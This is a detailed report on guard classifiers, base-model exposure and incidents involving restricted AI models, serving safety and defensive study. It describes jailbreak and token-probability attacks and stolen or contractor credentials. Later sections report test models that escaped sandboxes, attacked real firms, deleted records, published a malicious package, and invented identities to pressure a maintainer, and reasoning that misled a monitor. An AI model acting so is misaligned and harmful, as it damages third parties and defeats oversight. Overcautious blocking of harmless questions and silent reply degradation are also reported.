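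4. **Action.** The system passes the reply to the user, blocks it, or *falls back*, which means sending the request to another model that can do less harm.

An input check can't determine how the model will interpret an ambiguous request, and an output check that reads only the reply may not recognise the answer to a coded question. Many systems therefore use both checks.

Some guards also pass a warning to the model. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, tested a guard that blocks clearly dangerous requests and forwards the rest with a risk report at the top of the prompt. One version classifies the request in a single pass. A slower version, which worked better on long or disguised requests, uses an agent that gathers evidence with several tools. Both versions reduced attack success across five families of jailbreak. This approach relies on the model to act on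 the warning, so it would probably do little for a raw base model, which might treat the report as more text to continue.

### A worked example with two layers

Suppose users send 10,000 harmful requests and the guard misses 1% of them, so 100 reach the model. An aligned model that answers 5% of harmful requests would answer 5 of those, while a base model that answers 90% would answer 90.

These figures assume that the guard and the model fail independently. The general rule is

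P(harmful answer) = P(guard misses) × P(model answers, given that the guard missed)

The second probability may be well above 5%, because a disguise that fools the guard may also fool the model. If the aligned model answers half of the requests that get past the guard, 50 harmful answers reach users.

| Situation | Harmful answers from an aligned model | Harmful answers from a base model |
|---|---|---|
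| Guard working, independent failures | 5 | 90 |
| Guard working, and half of the requests that fool it also fool the aligned model | 50 | 90 |
| Guard down and failing open | 500 | 9,000 |

If the guard goes down, the aligned model avoids 8,500 harmful answers that the base model would give. An operator might miss this benefit and conclude from the second row that alignment training adds little, because there the aligned model still gives about half as many harmful answers as the base model.

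The last row also applies to harmful requests outside the guard's scope. A guard trained to recognise cyberattacks and biological weapons may not block requests for help with fraud or harassment. An aligned model refuses many of those requests by itself, whereas a base model would need a guard for every kind of harm the operator wants to prevent.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design that Anthropic's current guards build on. The team wrote a *constitution*, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model then generated example requests and replies for each kind, including translations and disguised versions, and the team used these examples to train an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it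 at any token. To cover a new threat, developers can change the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attacks on a prototype, nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique for getting most of the forbidden material. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical version. On 10,000 machine-written attacks, this version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

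Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both drawbacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their *exchange classifier* reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it, which closes the gap left by checking the reply alone. To save computing, a *probe* first screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to this larger classifier. The probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, much as Apple's safety adapters do. The combined system used about a fortieth of the computing of the exchange classifier alone and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours.

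A two-stage guard adds little compute because the second stage rarely runs. If the larger classifier uses half as much compute per request as the main model but runs on only 5% of requests, it adds 2.5% to the total. But it can't catch harmful requests that the probe misses, because it runs only on requests the probe flags. If the probe misses 0.5% of harmful requests and the larger classifier wrongly clears 0.5% of the rest, the guard misses about 1% of harmful requests. The probe therefore has to be very sensitive, even if it raises many false alarms for the second stage to clear.

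Small differences in the rate of false alarms matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful and the guard blocks 99 of them. If it also wrongly blocks 0.38% of the harmless ones, it produces about 3,800 false alarms, and only one block in 39 is correct. If it wrongly blocks only 0.05%, it produces about 500, and one block in six is correct.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

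Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, and Fable adds the stronger guard. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable's new classifiers cover four areas:

- cybersecurity
- biology and chemistry
- *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model
- work that would speed up the development of frontier AI, such as building systems for training large models

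The cybersecurity guard has the same two stages as *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe and then a separate language model, and their combined results determine whether it blocks. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks from automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long tasks in which the model uses tools.

When the guard flags a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. Opus 4.8 was then the company's next most capable model. The programming interface blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have another model answer.

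The fallback to Opus 4.8 limits what an attacker can gain even if that model complies. In a test of turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences absent, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Sending flagged requests to a model as capable as Mythos 5 but with fewer refusals would remove this limit.

At launch, Fable's safeguard for frontier AI development lowered the quality of the model's replies without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports the backlash. AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that secretly degrades its replies "categorically misaligned". Anthropic switched to a visible fallback the day after launch. Hidden degradation gives attackers less information about the guard, but honest users can't tell a blocked request from a bad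 answer.

### What kind of model is behind the guard?

Mythos 5 is a less restricted version, not an unaligned base model. Anthropic trained it in the usual way to be a helpful and harmless assistant, then lifted some of the external safeguards for vetted users. This fits the low rating Anthropic gave it for misaligned behaviour.

The model also refuses harmful requests on most subjects without the guard. Anthropic tested both versions with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Mythos 5, with no deployment safeguards, responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time, and Fable 5, with its classifiers running, 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. The new classifiers target a few technical fields, so for most of these requests, the refusals come from the model's own training.

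In cybersecurity, refusal depends much more on the guard. Mythos 5 carries out offensive tasks readily enough to score 88.4% on the Firefox test. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Fable's guard flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so an attacker may get some help from the model before being blocked. The attacks in the benchmark are also undisguised.

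A model with a low rate of misalignment can still be unsafe in other ways. Anthropic's June assessment found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of breaking rules. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the later Mythos 5.2 is less prone to breaking out of a *sandbox*, a closed environment for running a model. Fable's misuse classifiers mainly screen for dangerous requests and replies, so they may not flag a model that goes too far on a harmless task.

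Anthropic also keeps a more permissive type of model for testing, called a *helpful-only* model. Its harmlessness training has been left out or removed so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Testers used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5 to measure the danger from biological and chemical weapons. A guard in front of a helpful-only model would be much closer to the base-model column in the worked example than Fable's guard is.

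### How well did Fable's guard hold?

Anthropic's testers and outside groups attacked the cybersecurity safeguards before launch. Their results depend heavily on how much freedom the attacker had:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with a similar guard | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two successes on single tasks |
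| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then several steps of some longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with a similar guard | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
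| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed |
| An unnamed outside partner | Fable 5 | 30 published jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

Anthropic's launch announcement cites the 1,000 hours as evidence for Fable, but participants spent them attacking Opus 4.8. The two models' guards shared a classifier and used probes trained on the same data, though each probe read a different model. Participants also had no access to the programming interface and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily. The private contest targeted Fable itself but was much smaller.

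The last row seems to conflict with the UK AI Security Institute's result. The partner tried techniques that were already public, which Anthropic could train against, while the institute's team developed a new one for this guard. Within hours, the institute's team got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. By launch, it hadn't reliably completed a long attack but was still trying. The institute warns that the hours it spent don't show how strong Fable's guard is compared with others, because its team had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

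The automated attacker gives a better comparison between models. It could restart or rewind after a block and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, compared with 5% with Fable. Some tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, so the 5% completed with Fable may not represent much danger.

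Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. Its goal is to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before anyone uses them at scale. The classifiers therefore depend on monitoring, and Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days partly for this purpose.

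The first widely reported bypass came within days. Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Their report led to a US government order and a suspension of both models that lasted more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor, because Opus 4.8 and other weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong.

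Judging a bypass by what it adds to existing tools is sensible, but someone has to check how much it adds. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond those tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

### The cost in false alarms

Anthropic deliberately set Fable's guard to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a *safety margin*. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless or borderline material, so a small failure of the classifier does little damage.

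The safety margin also affected harmless questions. According to Understanding AI, asking "What is protein?" the day after launch was enough to make Fable fall back to Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

On average, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct blocks, and a session can contain many requests, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. The rate also varied widely between users. The launch version redirected most questions about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have seen fallbacks constantly, while a novelist might never see one.

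Anthropic has since made its safeguards stricter in one area and looser in another. The classifier it added after the Amazon report flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable could then discuss lab results and symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

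### Did version 5.2 change the design?

Both later releases kept the same basic design, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 in September and its announcement of version 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the release, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the two versions differ only in how permissive their safeguards are, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

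According to Pogorelec, however, the guard blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests of Fable 5.2, while Anthropic considers the protection no weaker than before. Both can be true if the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. If Anthropic had only raised the threshold for blocking, the guard would also miss more attacks. The drop in blocks fits either explanation, so a convincing comparison would also report how many harmful requests each version misses.

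### Should refusals live in the model, the guard or both?

The best argument for putting refusals in the model is that they stay with the weights. They still work if the guard crashes, if an internal tool calls the model directly, or if someone steals the weights, although a thief can remove them by fine-tuning. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example through theft.

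A large model may also understand a request better than a smaller classifier. In one test, a simulated user asked Mythos 5 for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what had been assembled through the earlier ones. A guard can also read the whole conversation, but it may not recognise what the parts would form together.

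Guards are better suited to *dual-use* requests, which can serve good or bad purposes. A defender looking for flaws in a company's software and a criminal planning to exploit them may send identical text. A model trained to refuse that text will refuse both of them. With a guard, the operator can lift the block for the defender and keep it for everyone else, without maintaining a second set of weights.

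As with a safety adapter, developers can update a guard without retraining the main model. Anthropic trained and tested the response to the Amazon report in about two weeks. Xu and colleagues add that a company using someone else's model through a programming interface can't retrain it, so an external guard may be its only option.

Anthropic uses both a separate guard and a model trained to refuse, and calls the combination "defense in depth". The main objection is that each layer refuses some harmless requests, and these refusals add up. The model seems to add few of them. Without its deployment safeguards, Mythos 5 refused only 0.03% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, so most of the false alarms that annoyed Fable's users came from the guard. Removing the model's own refusals would do little to help those users.

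A reasonable division is to train the model to refuse what no user should receive, and to let the guard decide on dual-use requests. This doesn't work with a raw base model, because the guard would have to recognise every kind of harm on its own.

Operators can also measure how much the second layer contributes by collecting harmful requests that got past the guard, sending them to the model in a closed test environment, and counting how many it answers. If the model answers 5%, the layers fail mostly on different requests. If it answers half, the same disguises work on both layers, and further training on those requests would help more than testing each layer separately again.

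## What does an attacker gain from reaching the base model?

An attacker who reaches the base model can get answers that the aligned model would refuse to give. How useful these answers are depends on the model's abilities and on the attacker's access, which can range from reading replies to holding a copy of the weights. Exposure adds little danger if anyone can already download an equally capable model, but it may add a great deal if the model is more capable than any public model.

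| Access | What an attacker can do | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Text replies only | Send requests, retry them and reword them | Every design, but mainly those where a request can reach the base model alone |
| Choice of model or settings | Switch to the base model, or weaken the component that refuses | Blends and routers with adjustable settings; servers that list the base model beside its adapters |
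| Token probabilities | Sample from the base model directly, or combine its scores with another model's | Blending and steering by a small model |
| Full weights | All of the above, plus retraining, with no monitoring | Adapters on a user's device; theft from any design |

### Text replies only

If the aligned model influences every token, an attacker with ordinary chat access can only retry and reword requests. In other designs, the same access is sometimes enough to reach the unaligned model alone. Apple's targeted alignment sends any request that its classifier labels safe to a model with no safety training, and a server that keeps responding after losing its safety adapter sends every request to such a model.

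*Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the common assumption that a base model is of little use to an attacker because it follows instructions poorly. The study used 240 harmful requests in eight categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm, on three sizes of Llama 2 and on two Chinese models, Baichuan2 and InternLM. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail, and the table gives the average of the five scores. The attack in the middle column required only the ability to send text to the model.

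| Model | Base model, plain request | Base model, under attack | Chat version retrained for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.83 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.13 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 2.24 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| InternLM 7B | 2.59 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

The first column partly supports the old belief, because replies to plain requests were fairly relevant (3.05 to 3.93) but scored only 1.52 to 2.18 for detail. Under attack, however, every base model outscored a chat model that the researchers had retrained for harm, and the larger Llama models did no better or worse than the smallest.

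The average is an imperfect measure of harm, because a clear and accurate refusal scores well on two of the five scales. The 13B base model still averaged 3.29 when given a prompt that Lin and colleagues had designed to turn base models into assistants, even though its relevance score fell to 1.32, which indicates mostly refusals or off-topic replies. But the attacked base models also beat the retrained chat models on relevance and detail individually, so the main conclusion holds. GPT-4 judged the replies from their text, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

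The 13B result also shows how much a base model's behaviour depends on who writes its prompt. An operator's careful prompt offers some protection inside an application, but none against someone who can send text directly to the model.

Later studies measured how often base models give harmful answers without a determined attacker. In *SafeEvo*, Llama 3 8B refused 48% of one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5 7B refused 35% and Mistral 7B refused 16%. On a second set, HarmBench, their attack success rates were 48%, 33% and 42%. Llama refused most often on the first set but complied most often on the second, so a model's refusal rate on one test is a poor guide to its behaviour on another. The judge and prompt format also affect the measured rate. In the AlignBeam experiments, the same Qwen base model gave unsafe replies to 53% of the standard HarmBench requests, compared with the 33% success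 rate in *SafeEvo*.

Another kind of test gives a base model the beginning of a harmful text and checks whether it continues. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a base model with ordinary training continued the text 44% of the time. The baseline model in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) did so only 9.89% of the time on a test of the same name. Keeping harmful text out of the training data doesn't guarantee a low rate. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared base models of 1.7 billion parameters and found that the one trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling.

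At the other extreme, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) gave 20 harmful prompts to each of 14 models and found that the base models complied at high rates, similar to those of models modified to stop refusing. The results vary too widely to support a single figure for base models. Results from plain requests probably understate what a determined attacker could get, given how much the scores rose in the 2024 study. None of these studies tested a frontier base model.

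### Choice of model or settings

An attacker who can choose the model or its settings can reach the base model without luck or clever wording. They can set λ to 0 in a blend, have a router use the base model for every word, set an adapter's scale to zero, or name the base model in a request.

The most dangerous setting may be one that blends a small share of the aligned model into the base model, because a raw base model follows instructions poorly. Such a blend could be more useful to an attacker than the base model alone if the improvement in instruction-following outweighs the added refusals. Where λ = 0 selects a supervised fine-tuned model, which already follows instructions, λ = 0 is probably the most dangerous setting.

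Stolen credentials for a trusted-access programme give a similar kind of choice. The thief can select a less restricted version such as Mythos 5.

### Token probabilities

Anyone who can read the base model's token probabilities can bypass the aligned model. Blending and proxy tuning are the most exposed because they have to pass these probabilities to the code that combines them. If the models run on different machines, the probabilities also cross a network. A guard doesn't need the probabilities, so an operator who uses a guard can keep them inside the model server.

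Two papers show that token probabilities can be more useful to an attacker than the base model's own text. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the full token probabilities of a base model and its aligned version to produce replies that were harmful about twice as often as the base model's. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a small unsafe model to steer a large aligned model whose token probabilities they could access, and reported attack success above 99% on two test sets.

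The first result means that a system that exposes both models' scores can be made to produce output more harmful than the base model's. The second applies to a large aligned model even when its base model is not on the server. Both teams tested only *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. They suggested that closed models could be vulnerable if their interfaces revealed enough probabilities, but left that for later work. Limiting what an interface reveals is therefore an important access control.

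### Full weights

An attacker who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the operator's guard, logs or usage limits, and the operator can't withdraw access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that people who hold the weights can retrain a model for harmful uses or undo its safety training. It adds that many users will lack the skill or motive to do so, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers.

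A base model's own refusals offer little protection against an attacker with this level of access. *SafeEvo* found refusal circuits that made up less than 1% of each of three base models. Disabling those circuits raised the models' attack success rates on HarmBench to between 88% and 91%.

A model's weights can also help an attacker against other models. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen et al., 2025) reports attacks made with full access to released parent models but no access to the versions fine-tuned from them. Average success rates against the fine-tuned versions of eight parents ranged from 62.6% to 89.0%. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski et al., 2025) describes a test of a defence against prompt injection. Attacks that used checkpoints interpolated between the undefended and defended weights defeated the defence in 90% of 20 cases, compared with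 6% in a standard test.

Neither 2025 paper used a raw base model. The parent models in Tan and colleagues' paper were aligned chat models, and the undefended model in the other paper already followed instructions. A leaked base model might help attackers in the same way against every product built on it, but these experiments don't measure how much. The results of both 2025 papers, like the two findings from 2024, come only from open-weight models.

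The audit result matters most for operators who merge weights on request and so keep both versions on the server. It is also useful for defense, because developers already have both sets of weights, and usually the real checkpoints between them, and can run this stricter test before release.

### How much ability survives when safeguards fail?

A harmful answer is more dangerous if it is correct. Disguising a request to get it past safeguards can make the model perform worse, a loss researchers call the *jailbreak tax*. Some defenders have hoped this tax would limit the damage from a successful attack.

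In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether jailbreaking makes a model less capable (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*). They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five biology benchmarks and compared the accuracy of Claude models with and without them. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning.

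The loss also varied by task, averaging 12.0% across the models on a benchmark that mostly tests recall and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that need more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on a multi-step agentic task, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost about 40%.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the averages describe what would happen if they did. The most effective one reduced Opus 4.6's performance by 2%. It also evaded the deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model much less capable. They measured the losses on harmless questions, in one family of models, and assumed that harmful tasks would show similar losses.

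An attacker with direct access to a less restricted version of the model doesn't need to disguise requests on topics it is free to answer, and so avoids the jailbreak tax. This advantage over a good jailbreak may now be only a few per cent for simple questions to a frontier model, but it could be much larger for long tasks if the preliminary 40% figure holds up. A raw base model also needs little or no disguise, but it follows instructions poorly, which makes it less useful. The 2024 study suggests that an attacker can overcome much of this weakness for single questions, but it didn't test long tasks that involve tools.

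### Does exposure add risk if the base model is already public?

*Added risk* is the difference between what an attacker can do with the exposed model and what the same attacker could do without it. If anyone can already download the base model and run it without monitoring, exposing it at an endpoint should add little direct misuse.

OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model of that time, and at most slightly ahead of other open models in biology. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored at or near the level of the larger gpt-oss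 on most of the biology tests. These rankings are now out of date, but it is still useful to test a model at its most dangerous and compare it with what people can already get.

The Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 is a more recent case. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models matched it, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. This suggests the bypass gave the researchers nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

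An attacker's gain from reaching the base model should be measured against what other available AI models offer, as well as against a web search. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Exposing one more model of similar ability would therefore add much less than the factor of 4.16 suggests. But the participants worked on computers rather than in a laboratory, and the study doesn't show that safeguards fail equally often on the most dangerous requests.

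The argument that a public base model adds little has several exceptions:

- **Hardware.** A 70-billion-parameter model needs far more memory than most personal computers have. An exposed endpoint gives attackers free use of the operator's machines.
- **Connections.** The operator's copy may have access to tools or customer records that a downloaded copy lacks.
- **Private training.** The operator may have trained the public model further on confidential data, in which case its copy is no longer the public one.
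- **Information about the parent.** Tan and colleagues' attacker has to know which parent a fine-tuned model came from. A server that lists its base model by name gives this away.
- **Ordinary users.** If a system fails open, customers who never tried to attack it may receive toxic or dangerous replies.

### How much could a closed frontier model add?

The gap between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how much a leak could add to what attackers can already use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best open-weight model in that field, GLM-5.3, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier.

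A few months' lead over open models can make a large difference. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced working exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in another test by the company, Mythos wrote an exploit for an already disclosed Windows kernel flaw in 31 minutes. Many organisations take longer than that to install a security update. An attacker's advantage would shrink as open models caught up, but the damage from exploits used in the meantime could last.

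These results support the claim that a closed frontier model could help attackers a great deal, but they come from a model fully trained as an assistant. A raw frontier base model would have much of the same knowledge but would lack the training to use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. An attacker who could only exchange text with it would probably benefit more from its answers to single questions than from its ability to carry out long attacks. A well-funded group that had the weights could add the missing training itself. Most attackers would gain more from access to a less restricted version like Mythos 5 than from access to its base model, because the less restricted version is ready to use.

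## How have restricted models been reached in practice?

The clearest public cases involve stolen customer keys, a contractor's access, and test machines with an open internet connection. None involved a raw base model or a blend of two models' logits. They still matter for the designs described above because an operator who keeps a base model running has to protect it with the same kinds of keys, contracts and networks.

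### Storm-2139: stolen keys and resold access

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that allegedly used Microsoft customers' accounts to sell access to AI models. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024 and named four defendants in February 2025. The description below is based on Microsoft's allegations, and no final judgment appears to be public.

The models ran on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which offers businesses OpenAI's GPT language models and DALL·E image models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), classifiers check both the prompts and the outputs, and the service rewrites image prompts to make them safer. A customer's software identifies itself with an *API key*, a secret string of 52 letters and numbers. The key shows which account a request belongs to but not who sent it.

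Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a statement published with the complaint, attributes the access to credentials that customers had left exposed publicly. Microsoft is more cautious in the complaint itself, where it alleges systematic theft from several customers but doesn't know how the group got every key. The group then altered what the services could do and resold access, often with several tiers of service and payment.

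The service offers both text and image models, but the harm Microsoft documents in its complaint consists of thousands of images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Three of the seven unnamed users apparently gained access without making anything that broke Microsoft's rules.

The number of buyers is uncertain. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* describes a message to Microsoft's lawyers about a chat server that offered Azure access for over $100. Microsoft also published an email that mentions a service with more than 3,500 users. Several of the emails came from suspected members of the scheme who were trying to blame each other, so these figures are weak evidence.

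The stolen keys let strangers into customers' accounts, and the content filters then failed to stop the images. Microsoft gives full control over the filters only to customers it has approved. Some approved customers can also turn off abuse monitoring, in which case Microsoft stores none of their prompts or outputs. A thief could do more damage with a key from a customer with either permission, because the looser settings may come with the key. It is unclear whether any of the stolen keys had these settings.

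A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Cracks Down on Malicious Copilot AI Use* adds that the company revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards.

The case is relevant to base models mainly because it shows demand, since people paid for access to filtered models even though someone had to get around the filters first. A key to an unfiltered base model would make that step unnecessary, and one leaked key could serve many buyers. But the case doesn't show how useful a base model's text would be to them.

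### Mythos Preview: access through a contractor

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, only to selected organisations for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), describes the programme as limiting access to secure partner and vendor environments with strong controls.

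On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic's spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic also said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. That statement leaves open whether anyone gained access, and for how long.

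The rest comes from Bloomberg's source, an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said that one member of the forum worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic, and that the group used that member's credentials to get in. Fortune (2026) also relays that the group worked out where the model was from information leaked in an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, and that it still had access when Bloomberg published. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story.

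Nobody has reported any harm. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, but that claim comes from the same source, and an outsider would need the usage logs to check it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the contractor's credentials gave access to people Anthropic had never vetted, and the model's location was too easy to guess. Hiding a model's address gives little protection against someone who has valid credentials and is looking for it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the unauthorized access to reliance on vendor environments instead of technical controls.

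This case resembles the exposure of a base model more closely than Storm-2139 does, because the group reportedly reached a restricted language model directly. However, Mythos Preview was a trained assistant, not a raw text predictor. The same risk would apply to any operator who puts a base model on a contractor's server for testing.

### Test models on the open internet

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed incidents in which AI models attacked real systems. Testers, not intruders, had run the models without their cyber safeguards on machines that could reach the internet.

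Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed a related incident on July 21. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler failure, in which the connection was already open.

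The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Anthropic had left out the usual classifiers and monitoring to measure the models' full abilities. The models kept their safety training, so they were neither base models nor helpful-only versions.

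AISI, by contrast, deliberately left internet access open so that the models could download tools. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

| Model and tester | What the model did | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6, Anthropic | Broke into outside systems when it couldn't abandon its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no worse than its other incidents |
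| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | It took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
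| Internal research model, Anthropic | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI | Took 19 unauthorised actions, including an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project | A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm |

AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort in which the model invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve its code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, in one of its 35 runs.

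### Did the missing safeguards matter?

Anthropic later ran several safeguards over the records of its three main incidents. The cyber classifiers from Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 all triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every record, and a single flag is enough to end a session. Testers turn these classifiers off because they are so sensitive that they would stop the exercise before it measured anything. With the classifiers off, safety depended on the sealed network and the models' judgement.

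A monitor that reads records afterwards did worse, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that the models had also shown two kinds of misalignment. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were reckless in pursuit of the task.

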